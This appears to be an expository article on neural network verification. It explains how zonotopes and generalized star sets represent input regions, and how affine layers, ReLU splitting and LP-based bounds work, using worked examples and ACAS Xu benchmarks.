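# Zonotopes and Generalized Star Sets for Verifying Neural Networks

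## The verification question and the operations it requires

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing can find faults but cannot rule them out, because it tries a finite number of inputs and a region contains infinitely many. One family of verification methods instead runs the network on the whole region at once. The verifier (the program that looks for the proof) stores the region as a geometric set, computes and stores the set that the first layer produces from it, and continues layer by layer to the output. How well this works depends heavily on the format used to store the sets. Two common formats are the zonotope and the generalized star set, or star set for short. Both write a region as a centre point plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but they limit the weights differently.

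The networks are feed-forward, meaning that they pass a vector of numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, Wx + b, to its input x, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector. A hidden layer then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), to each coordinate, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. The reachable set of a layer, or of the whole network, is the set of all values it can produce from a given input region.

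*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) defines the verification problem as deciding whether a network's reachable set for a given input region shares any point with an unsafe region of outputs. If it does, some input in the region produces an unsafe output and is a counterexample; otherwise, the network is safe on that region. The input and unsafe regions are both given as linear inequalities. A single linear inequality defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a polytope.

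Robustness to small input changes is the most studied case. A classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score. It is robust at a correctly labeled input x₀ if every input within ε of x₀ in each coordinate gets the same label. These inputs form a box, a region in which each coordinate has its own interval. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the required outcome as a list of inequalities in which the correct label outscores every other label. The requirement fails if any wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, so the unsafe region is a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong label, and the verifier has to rule out all of them.

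### ACAS Xu

The standard example of a safety property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its controller began as a lookup table of about 2 GB, which engineers compressed into 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 MB. The compression is inexact, so the networks may give advice that the table would not. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested *Reluplex* on these networks. They point out that earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot prove that a continuous function has no faults.

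Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in all. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and it recommends the one with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because the designers trained one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

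In the third of the ten properties written by Katz and colleagues, the intruder is straight ahead and closing. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the intruder's heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For inputs in this box, "clear of conflict" must never be the best-scoring advice. Lower scores are better, so an output is unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. All four inequalities must hold at once, so the unsafe region is an intersection of half-spaces and needs only one check, whereas robustness for a five-label classifier needs four checks.

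Reluplex, the 2017 verifier, proved property 3 on all 42 networks the property applied to, in a little under eight hours in total. Property 1 took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Some properties were false. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table.

The same work shows that verification time depends strongly on the size of the input region. At one test point, proving robustness for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds, and for changes of up to 0.1 it took about four hours.

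Those times are now out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 186 ACAS Xu instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on every network and the other six properties on one network each. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, three tools decided all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. ACAS Xu remains useful mainly for comparing tools, because so many papers report times on it.

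### Four operations on a set

A much smaller network shows what a verifier has to do with a set. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

Its output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Suppose that any output of 2.5 or more is unsafe.

To find the set of possible pairs (z₁, z₂), the verifier must apply an affine map to the whole square of possible inputs.

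The verifier then applies ReLU one coordinate at a time, which requires knowing each coordinate's range. If a unit's lowest possible input is zero or more, ReLU changes nothing. If its highest possible input is zero or less, ReLU replaces the coordinate with zero, which is another affine map. In the small network, both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so neither case applies. A unit whose input can be negative or positive over the current set is called unstable.

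To treat an unstable unit exactly, a verifier can split the set at zero by intersecting it with each of the half-spaces z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0, then continue with both parts. It uses the same operation at the output, where it intersects the final set with the half-spaces that define the unsafe region and checks whether the result is empty.

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, name three of these operations as fundamental: the affine map, the half-space intersection and the emptiness check. Computing the range of a coordinate is also fundamental, because without it the verifier could not tell which units are unstable and would have to split the set at every unit.

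On a polytope, the range and the emptiness check are both linear programs (LPs), which maximise or minimise a linear function under linear inequalities. Maximising and minimising z₁ gives its range, and if no point satisfies the inequalities, the set is empty. Some algorithms solve any LP in polynomial time. The popular simplex method lacks that guarantee but works well in practice. Even so, Bak, Dohmen and their co-authors describe LP solving as the usual bottleneck for star sets.

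### Exact answers and safe approximations

A verifier can work with an over-approximation of the reachable set, which contains every reachable value and possibly others. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the true reachable set, so the network is safe. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of values the network never produces. A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe network is safe, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Over-approximation preserves soundness but, on its own, loses completeness.

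The reason to accept that loss is that the exact question, whether some allowed input leads to an unsafe output, is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT into a network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

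1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up the clauses gives a total that reaches the number of clauses only when the assignment satisfies them all. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs extra units to exclude those. One way is to require that ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equal ½, which on the interval from 0 to 1 happens only at the two ends. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. The competition organisers put this translation to practical use: one benchmark encodes 100 random formulas with known answers as networks, in order to catch verifiers with bugs.

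The original proof had gaps in how it restricted inputs to 0 and 1 and in its argument that the problem lies in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both. For membership in NP, an unsafe case needs a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the offending input itself, but did not show that one with a reasonable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list that marks each ReLU unit as on or off. The network is affine on the inputs that match this list, so a linear program can check whether any of them is unsafe. It follows that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

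Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Having few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, does not remove the difficulty in general either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. For any fixed number of inputs, an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time by going through the regions on which the network is linear, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. The paper proves the problem W[1]-hard in that number, so no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed as inputs are added unless the same is possible for every problem in the class W[1].

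These are worst-case results, and problems in practice are often easier. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, but Bak and colleagues observe that the inputs in a typical verification problem produce far fewer. Some problems are still hard. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark had 60 robustness questions about image classifiers, deliberately including some that a leading verifier had failed to decide, and the best tool decided 38 of the 60.

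### Why boxes and lists of inequalities fall short

A box takes the least memory to store, with two numbers per coordinate for the lower and upper ends of an interval. The lower end of a weighted sum is the sum of the lowest possible terms, and the upper end is the sum of the highest possible terms. Applying ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the interval after ReLU. In the small network, z₁ and z₂ each get the interval [−2, 2], ReLU turns each into [0, 2], and the sum gives y the interval [0, 4]. This overlaps the unsafe outputs, so the box method is inconclusive.

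The true range of y is [0, 2], so the network is safe. When both hidden units are positive, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. When neither is positive, y is 0. An output of 4 would require z₁ = z₂ = 2 and hence x₁ = 2, which lies outside the input region.

Interval arithmetic loses precision before ReLU is applied. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that the inputs can produce form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The smallest box around it is a square of twice the area, and the bound of 4 comes from the corner (2, 2), which is outside the diamond. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls intervals "non-relational" because they bound each coordinate separately, without capturing how coordinates move together. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that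 computes x + (−x). The answer is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. In a deep network, each layer's input includes the surplus from the layer before. Later steps of a verifier can narrow the gap between [0, 4] and [0, 2] by using sets that keep the link between z₁ and z₂, and can remove it by cutting at the unstable units.

An obvious remedy is to store the exact polytope as a list of inequalities. This keeps every link between coordinates, and intersecting with a half-space costs almost nothing, since the verifier just adds a line to the list. The affine map is where the trouble lies. The first map of the small network happens to be easy, because one can reverse it: x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2. Substituting these into the input bounds gives

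−2 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2,

which is exactly the diamond.

Most maps in a network have no such inverse. The final sum in the small network turns two numbers into one, and the last layer of an ACAS Xu network turns 50 into five. To describe the result by inequalities, the verifier must eliminate the variables that disappear, 45 of them in the ACAS Xu case. The textbook method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs every lower bound on a variable with every upper bound. Removing one variable can therefore turn m inequalities into about m²/4, and the next removal starts from this longer list. The same problem arises in layers of equal width, because setting an inactive unit to zero also has no inverse.

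Storing the polytope's corners instead makes an affine map easy to apply, since each corner can be mapped separately, but there can be far too many corners to store. A box in 50 dimensions takes 100 inequalities to write down and has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Bak and colleagues single out converting between inequalities and corners as slow. Zonotopes and star sets avoid this conversion because their constraints are on the weights, and an affine map leaves those constraints unchanged.

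## Writing the input region as a zonotope or a star set

A star set has three parts: a centre c, a matrix G whose columns are the generators, and a predicate P, which is a condition on the weights. It contains every point of the form

x = c + Gα, where α lies in P.

The vector α holds one coefficient for each of the m generators. In n dimensions, c has n entries and G has n rows and m columns. The predicate is a list of linear inequalities on α, so P = {α : Cα ≤ d} is a polytope in the space of coefficients. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, write the whole set as ⟨c, G, P⟩.

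A zonotope is a star set whose predicate only bounds each coefficient separately, usually between −1 and 1. When the bounds are fixed at −1 and 1, the center c and generator matrix G describe the zonotope completely, so the verifier doesn't need to store a predicate.

The input region of the small network is the square with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. As a zonotope, it has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), so α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. As a star set, it has the same centre and generators, and its predicate consists of the inequalities α₁ ≤ 1, −α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ 1 and −α₂ ≤ 1.

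Althoff (2015), in *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes*, gives three interpretations of a zonotope, two of which are easy to picture. In the first, each generator g contributes a line segment from −g to g, and the zonotope contains every point reachable from the centre by moving some distance along each segment in turn. In the second, the zonotope is the projection of an m-dimensional cube into n dimensions. A star set can be pictured in this second way too, with an arbitrary polytope in place of the cube.

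Papers on star sets often call the generators "basis vectors" and the coefficients "predicate variables". The word "basis" is used loosely here, because the vectors may be linearly dependent.

### Origins in the analysis of control systems

Star sets come from the study of physical systems that follow linear differential equations. In *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) wanted to find all the states such a system can reach from a region of starting states. An existing method followed every corner of the starting polytope through time, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension.

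The alternative uses the superposition principle. In a linear system, the effect of shifting the starting state is proportional to the shift, and the effects of several shifts add up. One simulation from the centre and one from the tip of each generator are therefore enough. In n dimensions, this takes at most n + 1 simulations, whatever the shape of the starting region.

One of their examples is a car with a constant acceleration of 2 that starts with its velocity and position both between 2 and 4. The centre is (3, 3). After two units of time, a car that started there has velocity 7 and position 13. A car that started one unit faster ends one unit faster and two units further along. A car that started one unit further along ends one unit further along. Every reachable state therefore has the form

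velocity = 7 + α₁, position = 13 + 2α₁ + α₂,

with α₁ and α₂ still between −1 and 1. Only the centre and generators have changed.

If the car's starting states form a disc of radius 1 instead of a square, the same three simulations still work, and the predicate becomes α₁² + α₂² ≤ 1. Because the simulations don't depend on the predicate, Duggirala and Viswanathan could allow any condition. Their definition covers curved, unbounded and non-convex regions. In a non-convex region, a straight line between two points of the set may leave it. For this reason *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020) lists star sets among the non-convex formats, which can confuse a reader who knows them only from work on neural networks.

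Network verifiers use a narrower definition, which goes back to Bak and Duggirala's *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (2017) and requires the predicate to be a list of linear inequalities. Linear programs can then determine whether the set is empty and how far it extends in a given direction. There is no general, efficient way to determine either for an arbitrary predicate.

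Bak and Duggirala also removed the 2016 definition's limit of n generators in n dimensions. They studied systems that receive a new disturbance at every time step, and each disturbance adds generators. Their method handled a system with 10,914 dimensions. Verifying networks also requires removing this limit, because a layer can have fewer outputs than the input region has generators. For instance, the last layer of the small network turns two numbers into one.

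In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied this version to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. On ACAS Xu, their exact method ran more than 70 times faster than an earlier one that stored polytopes as inequalities. They attribute the speedup largely to the faster affine map.

Zonotopes had a longer history by then. Althoff traces their use for linear systems to Kühn, whose method Girard later extended to systems with uncertain inputs. Program analysers and collision-detection software also used them.

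### Converting a region into either format

Most verification problems start from a box, and a box converts directly into a zonotope. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the centre has the midpoint (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 in position i. The generator for that coordinate has the half-width (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In the third ACAS Xu property, the bounds on the distance (1,500 to 1,800 feet) and the angle (within 0.06 radians) become

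distance = 1650 + 150α₁, angle = 0.06α₂,

and the other three inputs follow the same pattern, which makes five generators in all. An input with a fixed value needs no generator. A robustness problem that lets every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image vary needs 784.

Any polytope converts into a star set with no arithmetic. Bak and Duggirala point out that one can take the origin as the centre, the identity matrix as G, and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate, with each xᵢ renamed αᵢ. This works because x = 0 + Iα means x = α.

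To turn a zonotope into a star set, the verifier writes the bounds on its m coefficients as 2m inequalities. Not every star set is a zonotope, so for the reverse conversion the verifier may have to use a zonotope that encloses the star set.

Some zonotopes have coefficients with other bounds than −1 and 1. Teuber and colleagues allow any interval, and so do Bak and colleagues in their 2024 work on hexatopes. The two definitions describe the same sets. If αⱼ ranges from lⱼ to uⱼ, one can write it as

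αⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + βⱼ(uⱼ − lⱼ)/2,

where the new coefficient βⱼ ranges from −1 to 1. Substituting this into c + Gα moves the centre by (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 times the generator gⱼ and multiplies gⱼ by (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2. For example, the right half of the input square has α₁ between 0 and 1. Rescaling moves the centre from (0, 0) to (½, 0) and shortens the first generator from (1, 0) to (½, 0), while the second stays as it was. Verifiers use this step whenever they manage to tighten the bounds on a zonotope's coefficients.

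Verification software provides these conversions. VeriVITAL's *Set Representations*, part of the documentation for the verifier NNV, lists one command that turns a box into a star set and another that turns it into a zonotope. It also lists variants such as ImageStar, whose centre and generators are images instead of vectors.

### Which shapes each format can hold

If a coefficient vector α satisfies the zonotope's bounds, so does −α. The zonotope therefore contains c − Gα whenever it contains c + Gα, so it is symmetric about its centre c. It is also never empty, because α = 0 satisfies the bounds and gives the centre itself.

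A triangle is the simplest polytope that breaks this symmetry. Take the star set with centre (0, 0), the identity matrix as G, and the predicate

α₁ ≤ 1 and |α₂| ≤ α₁.

The second condition stands for two linear inequalities, α₂ ≤ α₁ and −α₂ ≤ α₁. The set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A centrally symmetric polygon has an even number of corners, because reflection through its centre pairs each corner with a different one. Zonotopes are centrally symmetric and a triangle has three corners, so no zonotope equals this set. The smallest zonotopes that contain it have area 2, twice the area of the triangle. One of them is the box with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

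In the small network, this triangle is the part of the input square where both hidden units receive inputs of zero or more. This happens when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which together mean |x₂| ≤ x₁. A verifier that treats the two ReLU units exactly has to represent this region, and a star set can do so without adding any points.

In three or more dimensions the restriction is tighter because, as Althoff notes, the faces of a zonotope must be centrally symmetric too. A regular octahedron is centrally symmetric, but it is not a zonotope because its triangular faces are not centrally symmetric.

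The input region in a robustness problem can be an octahedron. According to Liu and colleagues, two common measures of change lead to linear constraints. One is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and limiting it gives a box. The other is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Limiting that sum to ε gives a diamond in two dimensions, which is a zonotope, and an octahedron in three, which is not.

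A star set can represent the ℓ₁ region in any number of dimensions. Describing the region directly takes 2ⁿ inequalities for n inputs, one for each combination of signs. A shorter description adds n coefficients t₁, …, tₙ whose generators are all zero, so they do not affect the point x. The predicate then requires −tᵢ ≤ αᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε, which is 2n + 1 inequalities.

A star set can be any polytope, including the empty one. Every allowed α produces a point, so the set is empty exactly when no α satisfies the predicate. This happens, for example, when the predicate contains both α₁ ≤ 0 and α₁ ≥ 1. JuliaReach's *Star*, the documentation of a star-set type for the Julia programming language, defines an emptiness test that checks only the predicate, not the centre or generators. Representing empty sets is useful because a verifier that adds constraints as it goes will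 sometimes reach a combination that no input can satisfy, and can then drop that case.

The name "centre" suits a zonotope better than a star set. In the triangle above, the centre (0, 0) is a corner. If a verifier converts the ACAS Xu input box by taking c = 0, the distance becomes α₁ with 1500 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1800, and the centre lies far outside the set. The same distance range can also be written as 1650 + 150α₁ with −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, so one set can have many centres, depending on how it is written. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* calls c an "anchor" point, which is closer to its role, since the generators are displacements from c. The point c belongs to the set only if the predicate allows α = 0 or another α that gives the same point.

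### Passing through an affine layer

Suppose that a layer computes Wx + b and that its inputs form the star set ⟨c, G, P⟩. For any allowed coefficients α,

W(c + Gα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)α.

The right-hand side is again a centre plus weighted generators, with the same α. Letting α run over all of P gives every output of the layer and nothing else, so the exact image is

⟨Wc + b, WG, P⟩.

The bias shifts the centre but does not change the generators, because they represent differences between points. The argument holds for any P, so it also covers zonotopes, which always map to zonotopes. W does not need to be invertible.

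In the first layer of the small network, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b is zero. The centre stays at (0, 0). Since G is the identity matrix, WG equals W, and the new generators are its columns:

(z₁, z₂) = α₁(1, 1) + α₂(1, −1).

Setting each coefficient to −1 or 1 gives the four corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so this set is exactly the diamond.

The final sum z₁ + z₂ shows what happens when W has no inverse. If the network had no ReLU units, the output would be

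y = (α₁ + α₂) + (α₁ − α₂) = 2α₁.

The two contributions of α₂ cancel, so the last generator matrix is the single row (2, 0). Interval arithmetic would not capture this cancellation. A zonotope also gives exactly 0 for the network that computes x + (−x).

If W has q rows and n columns, computing Wc takes qn multiplications, and computing WG takes qn for each of the m generators. The total is qn(m + 1) multiplications, the same as for running the layer on m + 1 separate points. The small network's first layer takes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 multiplications.

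For one input, the affine layers of an ACAS Xu network require 13,000 multiplications: 250 in the first layer, 2,500 in each of the next five and 250 in the last. A set with five generators requires six times as many, or 78,000, if the number of generators stays at five. Some ways of handling ReLU add generators, so the later layers require more multiplications.

*Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) reports that applying a non-invertible matrix to a list of inequalities has a computational complexity exponential in the dimension. For a format in which the matrix also multiplies a starting point and a list of generators, the reported complexity is proportional to qnm.

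### Tracing an output back to its inputs

Because an affine layer changes c and G but not α, the same coefficients identify a point at every stage. In the small network, the hidden values (2, 0) come from α = (1, 1), so the input that produced them is (1, 1). Once we know α, we can find the input without solving the layer's equations backwards. Bak and Duggirala used this in control systems to recover a whole unsafe run, calculating the state at each earlier time step from a single α.

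ReLU preserves the link between input and output if the verifier handles it exactly. On any part of the input region where no unit switches between on and off, the network is affine, so the original coefficients still describe both the input and the output. Tran and colleagues use this to find every counterexample at once. They add the inequalities of the unsafe region to the output set's predicate, then combine the new predicate with the original input centre and generators.

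To see this in the small network, suppose that outputs of 1 or more were unsafe, instead of 2.5 or more. In the triangle where both hidden units are on, y = 2α₁, so the output is unsafe when α₁ ≥ ½. If we add this constraint to the triangle's predicate and combine it with the input centre and generators, we get the trapezoid of inputs with ½ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ x₁. Every input in it is a counterexample.

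Over-approximation weakens the link, because the coefficients of an added output point may not lead to a real counterexample.

Shared coefficients also make it possible to compare two networks, such as an original and its compressed version. Teuber and colleagues pass the same input set through both, so a given α yields both networks' outputs for the same input. The difference between the outputs is another star set, whose centre and generators are the differences between those of the two output sets. Suppose one network outputs 2α₁ and the other 2.1α₁, with α₁ between −1 and 1. Comparing only their ranges, [−2, 2] and [−2.1, 2.1], allows a difference as large as 4.1. Subtracting them with the shared coefficient gives 0.1α₁, whose magnitude is at most 0.1.

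### How much the format saves

A short list of generators can describe a polytope with a great many facets, the flat pieces of its boundary. In n dimensions, any n − 1 generators that point in independent directions span a facet, and symmetry supplies a second, parallel facet on the opposite side. There are C(m, n − 1) ways to choose n − 1 generators from m, so the zonotope can have up to

2 · C(m, n − 1)

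facets, a count that Althoff also gives. For the diamond, with two generators in two dimensions, this is 2 × 2 = 4.

If a layer maps a box of 50 uncertain values to five outputs, the resulting zonotope has 50 generators in five dimensions. The formula gives 2 × 230,300 = 460,600 facets. Writing these facets as inequalities takes about 2.8 million numbers, six for each facet, while the centre and generators take 255.

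Althoff's result also gives the inequalities themselves. If η is a vector perpendicular to the n − 1 chosen generators, the two facets correspond to

|η · (x − c)| ≤ |η · g₁| + … + |η · gₘ|.

For the diamond, the vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to the generator (1, 1), and the right-hand side is 0 + 2, which gives |z₁ − z₂| ≤ 2. This is one of the two conditions found earlier by inverting the first layer.

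A star set must also store its predicate, but an affine layer adds no constraints to it, however many facets the image has. Generators do make it harder to test whether a given point x belongs to the set. A verifier can check a list of inequalities by substituting x into each one, but with generators it has to find coefficients α that satisfy both c + Gα = x and the bounds or predicate, which in general takes a linear program, even for a zonotope.

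## Finding the range of a unit by formula or by linear program

To find the unstable units, a verifier has to bound each unit's input over the current set. The exact method of Bak and colleagues needs only the sign of that input. Methods that over-approximate ReLU need both the lower and upper bounds, because these determine how much the methods add to the set.

Bounds that are too wide are safe but create extra work. Suppose the verifier has restricted the inputs of the small network to the triangle |x₂| ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. On this triangle, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0 to 2, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. A verifier that still used the bounds −2 and 2 from the whole input square would treat the unit as unstable and unnecessarily split or over-approximate the set.

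The verifier finds each bound of unit j by maximising a linear function over the set. For the upper bound, it maximises v·x, where the fixed direction v has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For the lower bound, it maximises −v·x and changes the sign of the result.

### The formula for a zonotope

Substituting x = c + Gα into v·x gives

v·x = v·c + α₁(v·g₁) + … + αₘ(v·gₘ).

The first term is fixed. Each coefficient appears in only one of the other terms, and its interval does not depend on the other coefficients, so the verifier can choose each one alone. With αᵢ between −1 and 1, the best choice is 1 if v·gᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Either way the term becomes |v·gᵢ|, so

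maximum of v·x = v·c + |v·g₁| + … + |v·gₘ|.

The minimum is v·c minus the same sum. Both values are exact, because the chosen coefficients give a point of the zonotope. In their version of the formula, Bak and colleagues appear to have printed vᵢ where they mean gᵢ, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) misprints the minimum with a plus sign before the sum.

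When v picks out a single unit, v·gᵢ is an entry of G, so the range of unit j is cⱼ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row j. In the small network, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the centre is zero, so both hidden units range from −2 to 2. A unit with centre value 3 and row (1, −0.5, 1) would range from 0.5 to 5.5, so ReLU would not change it.

The formula works in any other direction. For the sum z₁ + z₂, v is (1, 1) and its dot products with the two generators are 2 and 0, so the maximum is 2. Adding the separate upper bounds of z₁ and z₂ would give 4.

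If αᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ instead, let w = Gᵀv, so that wᵢ = v·gᵢ. The term wᵢαᵢ is largest at one end of the interval, which gives

maximum of v·x = v·c + max(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + max(wₘlₘ, wₘuₘ).

On the right half of the input square, for example, α₁ runs from 0 to 1 and α₂ from −1 to 1, so z₁ = α₁ + α₂ ranges from −1 to 2.

To bound all n units of a layer, the verifier sums the absolute values in each row of the n × m matrix G, which takes about nm operations. For 50 units and five generators, that is 250 operations. Computing G from the previous layer's 50 outputs took 12,500 multiplications, so the bounds add very little computation.

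### The linear program for a star set

For a star set, the same substitution leads to the problem

maximise w·α subject to Cα ≤ d, where w = Gᵀv.

Adding v·c to the maximum gives the upper bound. Finding that maximum is a linear program in m variables, with one constraint for each inequality in the predicate. The lower bound takes a second linear program, so a layer of n units needs up to 2n. For an ACAS Xu network, that is up to 100 per layer and 600 for all six layers, each time the verifier takes a set through the network. An exact method can skip the upper bound when a unit's lower bound is zero or more, because ReLU then leaves the unit's value unchanged.

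The triangle shows why the formula no longer works. Its predicate is α₁ ≤ 1 and |α₂| ≤ α₁, so α₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and α₂ from −1 to 1. Minimizing each one separately would give z₁ = α₁ + α₂ a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1. But α₂ must be 0 when α₁ is 0, so no point of the triangle has both α₁ = 0 and α₂ = −1, and the true minimum is 0.

The value −1 is a valid lower bound, because the box formed by the two intervals contains the triangle. But it isn't tight, and it makes a stable unit look unstable. Neither interval can be shortened without excluding part of the triangle. A tighter bound requires the inequalities that link the coefficients, and a linear program takes all of them into account.

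### Proving a bound by adding inequalities

On the triangle, both hidden units are on and the network's output is y = 2α₁. If the verifier used only the original interval for α₁, from −1 to 1, it would put the minimum of y at −2. The true minimum is 0, and the proof takes one line:

2α₁ = (α₁ − α₂) + (α₁ + α₂).

The predicate requires both bracketed terms to be at least zero, so y cannot be negative. The point α = (0, 0) gives y = 0, so the minimum of y is 0.

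Linear programming duality generalises this argument. Take the inequalities Cα ≤ d, multiply each by a number that is zero or more, and add them up. Let λ be the vector of these multipliers. If they satisfy Cᵀλ = w, the left-hand sides add up to w·α, and so

w·α = λ·(Cα) ≤ λ·d

for every allowed α. Every such λ therefore proves an upper bound, a fact known as weak duality. The search for the λ with the smallest λ·d is another linear program, the dual of the first. Strong duality states that when the original problem has a finite maximum, the best λ proves exactly that maximum. The predicate of a star set is a polytope, so unless it is empty, the maximum is always finite and a proof of this kind always exists.

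For the triangle, the inequalities are

α₁ ≤ 1, −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.

The multipliers 0, 1 and 1 give −2α₁ ≤ 0, as in the one-line proof. The multipliers 2, 1 and 0 give α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2, the upper bound of z₁.

For a zonotope, the best multipliers can be found without a search because each coefficient αᵢ appears only in the constraints αᵢ ≤ 1 and −αᵢ ≤ 1. Multiplying one of these by |wᵢ| and the other by zero, then adding over all i, gives the sum of absolute values in the formula.

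Duality can also be used to prove that a set is empty. Whenever a predicate has no solution, some combination of its inequalities produces a contradiction. For example, α₁ ≤ 0 and −α₁ ≤ −1 add up to 0 ≤ −1, so no α₁ satisfies both.

Stopping a linear program solver early is safe if the solver works with valid dual multipliers, because the maximum it returns is then too high, which makes the result less precise but still sound. A solver that instead searches among allowed points and stops before reaching the best one returns a maximum that is too low, so the verifier may treat an unstable unit as stable.

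### What a linear program costs

In the verifier of Teuber and colleagues, the time spent on linear programs was one of two bottlenecks, along with the number of splits.

The first polynomial-time methods for linear programs were Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 and the interior-point methods that Karmarkar introduced in 1984. With these methods, the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of bits in the data, so the same problem with longer decimals may take more steps. Huiberts explains this for the ellipsoid method in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The zonotope formula is strongly polynomial, since it takes about m operations per unit whatever the entries of G are.

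When Bak and colleagues proposed hexatopes in 2024, no strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs was known, which was one reason to look for restricted predicates that faster minimum-cost flow algorithms could handle. In *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2025) covered problems with at most two non-zero entries in every row, or at most two in every column. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still listed the general case as an open question. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI settled it on 24 November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. The new guarantee concerns how the worst case grows and does not by itself make a star-set verifier faster.

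Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes the simplex method geometrically. The constraints are flat boundaries that enclose a polyhedron, and the method follows a path along its corners. Suppose we want to maximise α₁ + α₂ over the earlier triangle, with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The value at (0, 0) is 0. Moving along an edge to (1, 1) raises it to 2, and both edges from there lower it, so the method stops. Because polytopes have no dents, a corner with a higher value than all its neighbours is the best point overall.

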